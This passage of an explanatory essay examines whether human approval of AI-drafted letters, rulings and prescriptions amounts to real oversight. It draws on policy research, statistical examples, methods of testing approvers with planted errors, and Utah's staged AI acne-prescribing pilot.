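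But a reason to read carefully doesn't help much if the approver lacks the time or ability to spot errors. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Assigning responsibility is still worthwhile, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the draft.

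In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Worse, the promise of human oversight makes flawed software look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to frontline staff. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review that case before going ahead.

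One reply is that people do catch some errors, as they did in dictated medical notes, and an imperfect check is better than none.

This works if the organization would have used the AI anyway. If it adopted the AI only because a human would check every draft, then the approval policy is also a cause of the errors that get through. Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable even if the general conclusion about human ability is too pessimistic.

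Others would move oversight away from individual approvals. An organization can limit in advance what the AI may do, check a random sample thoroughly and track what happens to the people affected. Suppose an office sends 20,000 letters a year and can spend 8 minutes checking each. In the same time, it could spend 80 minutes on each of 2,000 randomly chosen letters, which is long enough to reread the file, call the applicant and notice what the draft left out.

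No human considers the cases behind the other 18,000 letters, which is why the ICO doesn't accept spot checks as meaningful involvement. Outcomes can also be misleading, because an applicant who gives up after a wrongful refusal looks the same in the statistics as one who was rightly refused. Sampling makes more sense where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as a delayed refund. Where a mistake could lead to a wrongful eviction or a missed blood clot, someone needs to catch it before the decision takes effect.

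Jordan Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, published on a Harvard law journal's website in April 2026, recommends that agencies supervise language models much as they supervise junior employees. Ascher argues that agencies shouldn't generate more text than their staff can evaluate, and shouldn't use a model where checking its work takes as much effort as doing it. For example, a lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but checking a model's claim that the rule fits every relevant decision means doing most of the research again.

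Public comments are a harder case because an agency may have to read them all itself to find out whether a model missed an important objection. Ascher suggests testing the model on comments from past rules and comparing its results with the analysis the agency already has. Based on these principles, Ascher is extremely skeptical of plans to automate most of the work, such as the Transportation Department's.

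Ascher also points out that these risks are familiar, since senior officials have always relied on fallible subordinates. The comparison holds for a single draft, but it is less reassuring when one model replaces all of an agency's junior lawyers, who don't all make the same mistake. Ascher advises asking the model the same question several times, which reveals random errors but not a bias that appears in every answer.

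### When one model writes all the drafts

Suppose 100 officials each draft fines for an agency. Some are harsh and some lenient, with a standard deviation of 6 points between them. If their leans are independent, the standard deviation of the agency's average lean is

6 / √100 = 0.6 points

If the agency replaces them with a model whose lean is as unpredictable as one official's, the standard deviation of the agency's average lean rises tenfold, to 6 points.

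This exaggerates the difference, because colleagues who share training and templates tend to lean the same way. If the correlation between any two officials' leans is 0.3, the standard deviation of their average lean is

6 × √(0.3 + 0.7/100) ≈ 3.3 points

The model is still worse by this measure, but less than twice as bad. It also benefits the individual, whose fine no longer depends on which official happened to draft it.

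A bias that runs through all of a model's drafts can be impossible for an approver to notice. If the drafts lower an office's approval rate from 60% to 57%, an official who reviews 50 files would approve 28 or 29 instead of 30, while chance alone typically moves that number by three or four. Over 10,000 files, the same bias would add 300 refusals, while chance would typically account for only about 50. Someone who analyzes all the files together can find a problem that no careful reader of individual drafts could see, provided they know what the approval rate should be. They may then be able to fix it everywhere by changing the model or its instructions, which is much easier than retraining 100 officials.

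A simpler problem is that the approver may not have time to read everything. A model can easily write 500 letters of 600 words in a day. At 240 words per minute, reading them all once takes almost 21 hours. An approver with six hours has 43 seconds per letter, enough to read less than a third of it.

### What an approver needs

Approval can't work as oversight unless the approver can refuse. Formal authority to refuse isn't enough if refusing leaves a patient without an answer that day, or if staff must justify each refusal in writing but can approve with a click. An office should make sending a draft back about as easy as signing it, and have someone else available to handle the case.

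The approver also needs enough time to check each draft. If a proper check takes 8 minutes and the approver has six hours a day, they can check at most 45 drafts. If an office sends each approver 500 a day, most won't get a proper check.

Independent information, such as the security analysts' knowledge of their campus, matters just as much. When the same model summarizes the evidence and drafts the decision, the summary and draft may agree even if both are wrong. Approvers should at least be able to open the original documents, and sometimes to phone the person concerned.

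Finally, an office should record the cases in which the approver changed the result. In *Cojocaru*, the arguments the judge rejected were better evidence of independent thought than the 47 paragraphs she wrote herself. An office can keep the same kind of evidence by saving each original draft and noting when the final version differs in verdict, amount or deadline, not just in wording.

An empty record leaves the office with no evidence that approvers ever refuse anything, though it doesn't prove that they are careless. Setting a target for changes would make the record even less useful, because staff would soon learn to meet it by making a few harmless ones.

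The mammogram experiment suggests that an approver can meet all these conditions and still follow a wrong draft, so an office has to test whether approval works.

### How to test an approval step

Planting errors is the most direct test of whether approvers catch mistakes. Suppose an office slips 60 faulty drafts into the normal flow and its approvers miss 42 of them. The miss rate is 42/60 = 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of

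0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 60) ≈ 0.70 ± 0.12

or roughly 58% to 82%. That is enough to reject a claim that approvers catch most errors. It isn't enough to evaluate a modest improvement. If the office then trained its staff and they missed 55% of another 60, the drop could still be due to chance. The interval is also too narrow if a few people reviewed all 60 drafts, because one careless approver could account for many of the misses.

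The planted errors should resemble the model's real mistakes, including omissions. A test full of misspelled names would make the approvers look much better at catching errors than they are. The office should also count how often approvers change or reject drafts that were fine, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

If one draft in five contains a planted fault, the test is quick, but staff may read more suspiciously than usual. If one in 100 does, collecting 60 cases takes 6,000 drafts. Ten approvers who each check 45 drafts a day would need about 13 working days, which is manageable for a large office but not for a small clinic. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and screeners find out immediately whether they missed one.

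Planting errors in drafts doesn't measure how far a draft moves decisions when there is no clear right answer. To measure that, an office can randomly assign drafts with opposite recommendations, as in the invented licensing office. With 100 files in each group, that office's effect of 45 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 33 to 57. Detecting smaller effects takes many more files. An office would need roughly 390 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect when officials approve about half the files.

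An agency can measure how much drafts influence its officials by hiding the draft for a random sample of files and asking officials to decide without it. Suppose these blind decisions match the hidden draft 80% of the time, while decisions on the other files match the visible draft 95% of the time. Seeing the draft would then have increased agreement by 15 percentage points. The increase could mean that the draft helped officials avoid mistakes or that it led them away from good decisions. To find out which, a panel can review the files where the blind decision differed from the draft, without knowing which recommendation came from the official and which from the AI.

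Two officials who decide the same files blind will also disagree on some of them. If they agree on only 80% of files, an AI draft that matches one official's decision on 80% is doing about as well as a colleague would.

All this takes a manageable amount of staff time. If a review takes 8 minutes and an unaided decision takes 20, then 60 planted errors, 200 files with randomly assigned drafts and 200 blind decisions take about 100 hours. For the office with 20,000 letters a year, that is about 4% of its annual approval time.

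The ethical problems are more serious, because a real applicant could lose a license by chance or a real patient could receive a planted error. Software can hold back a planted draft after the approver signs it and replace it with a sound one, but someone could get hurt if that safeguard fails or the correct reply arrives late. Copies of closed cases are safer for testing dangerous errors and opposite recommendations. Approvers may behave differently if they recognize the copies as tests, so the office should mix them in with live work where it can.

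Staff should know the office runs such tests, even if they don't know which drafts it uses. The results are best used to change workloads, drafts and training. If managers use them to discipline people, approvers will learn to look for the kind of error managers plant and may neglect other kinds.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is loosening human approval in stages. Since October 5, 2026, an app from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne creams and other topical treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how physicians review the prescriptions. The last column applies the British regulator's draft test, which has no legal force in Utah.

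| Stage | Patients | Physician's review | Meaningful involvement in each decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | Possibly |
| 2 | 500 | Daily, after the AI has prescribed | No, it comes too late |
| 3 | Later patients | A weekly sample, after the AI has prescribed | No, and most may get no review |

The risks are fairly small. The AI can only choose from treatments that Utah approved in advance, and it may not treat severe acne or prescribe pills. These rules, set before the first patient signed up, therefore prevent many of the mistakes that a physician would otherwise have to catch when approving a treatment.

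The test for moving from one stage to the next is less reassuring. Utah's AI office says that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and that a tool ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check its work before it advances. But if a physician has already seen the AI's recommendation, their agreement measures decision survival, and a physician who signs everything would produce a perfect score. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. That figure has the same weakness unless the clinicians made their own decisions before seeing the recommendations. Utah could fix this with little extra work by having a physician choose a treatment from the photos and patient data before seeing the AI's choice, then comparing the two.

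A hundred patients is also a small number for detecting rare harm. Even if physicians reviewed perfectly and found no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3%.

Utah has already had a dispute over this approach. An earlier pilot with the company Doctronic lets an AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot. That same month, the physician Eric Bressman called Utah's approach a flawed playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026).

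The state has changed Doctronic's agreement so that physicians must review 250 renewals in each group of medicines, rather than 250 overall, before the AI can renew that group on its own. Physicians then check a random sample of around 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If they find no serious mistakes in the first 250 cases, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1.2%.

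As approval requirements loosen, a physician's name on a prescription becomes weaker evidence that a physician reviewed it. Utah requires every prescription to be issued under a physician's license, so in the third stage physicians will be responsible for prescriptions they may never have seen. The state reduces the risk that they become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over, by making the company answerable too. Nolla's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the state bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service, and participants must have insurance that covers AI-related risks or self-insure.

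At that point, oversight depends largely on the weekly sample. If 2% of prescriptions are wrong and physicians spot every mistake they look at, a sample of 50 will reveal about one mistake a week. A sample of 10 will reveal about one every five weeks, and by then the same mistake may have affected many more patients.
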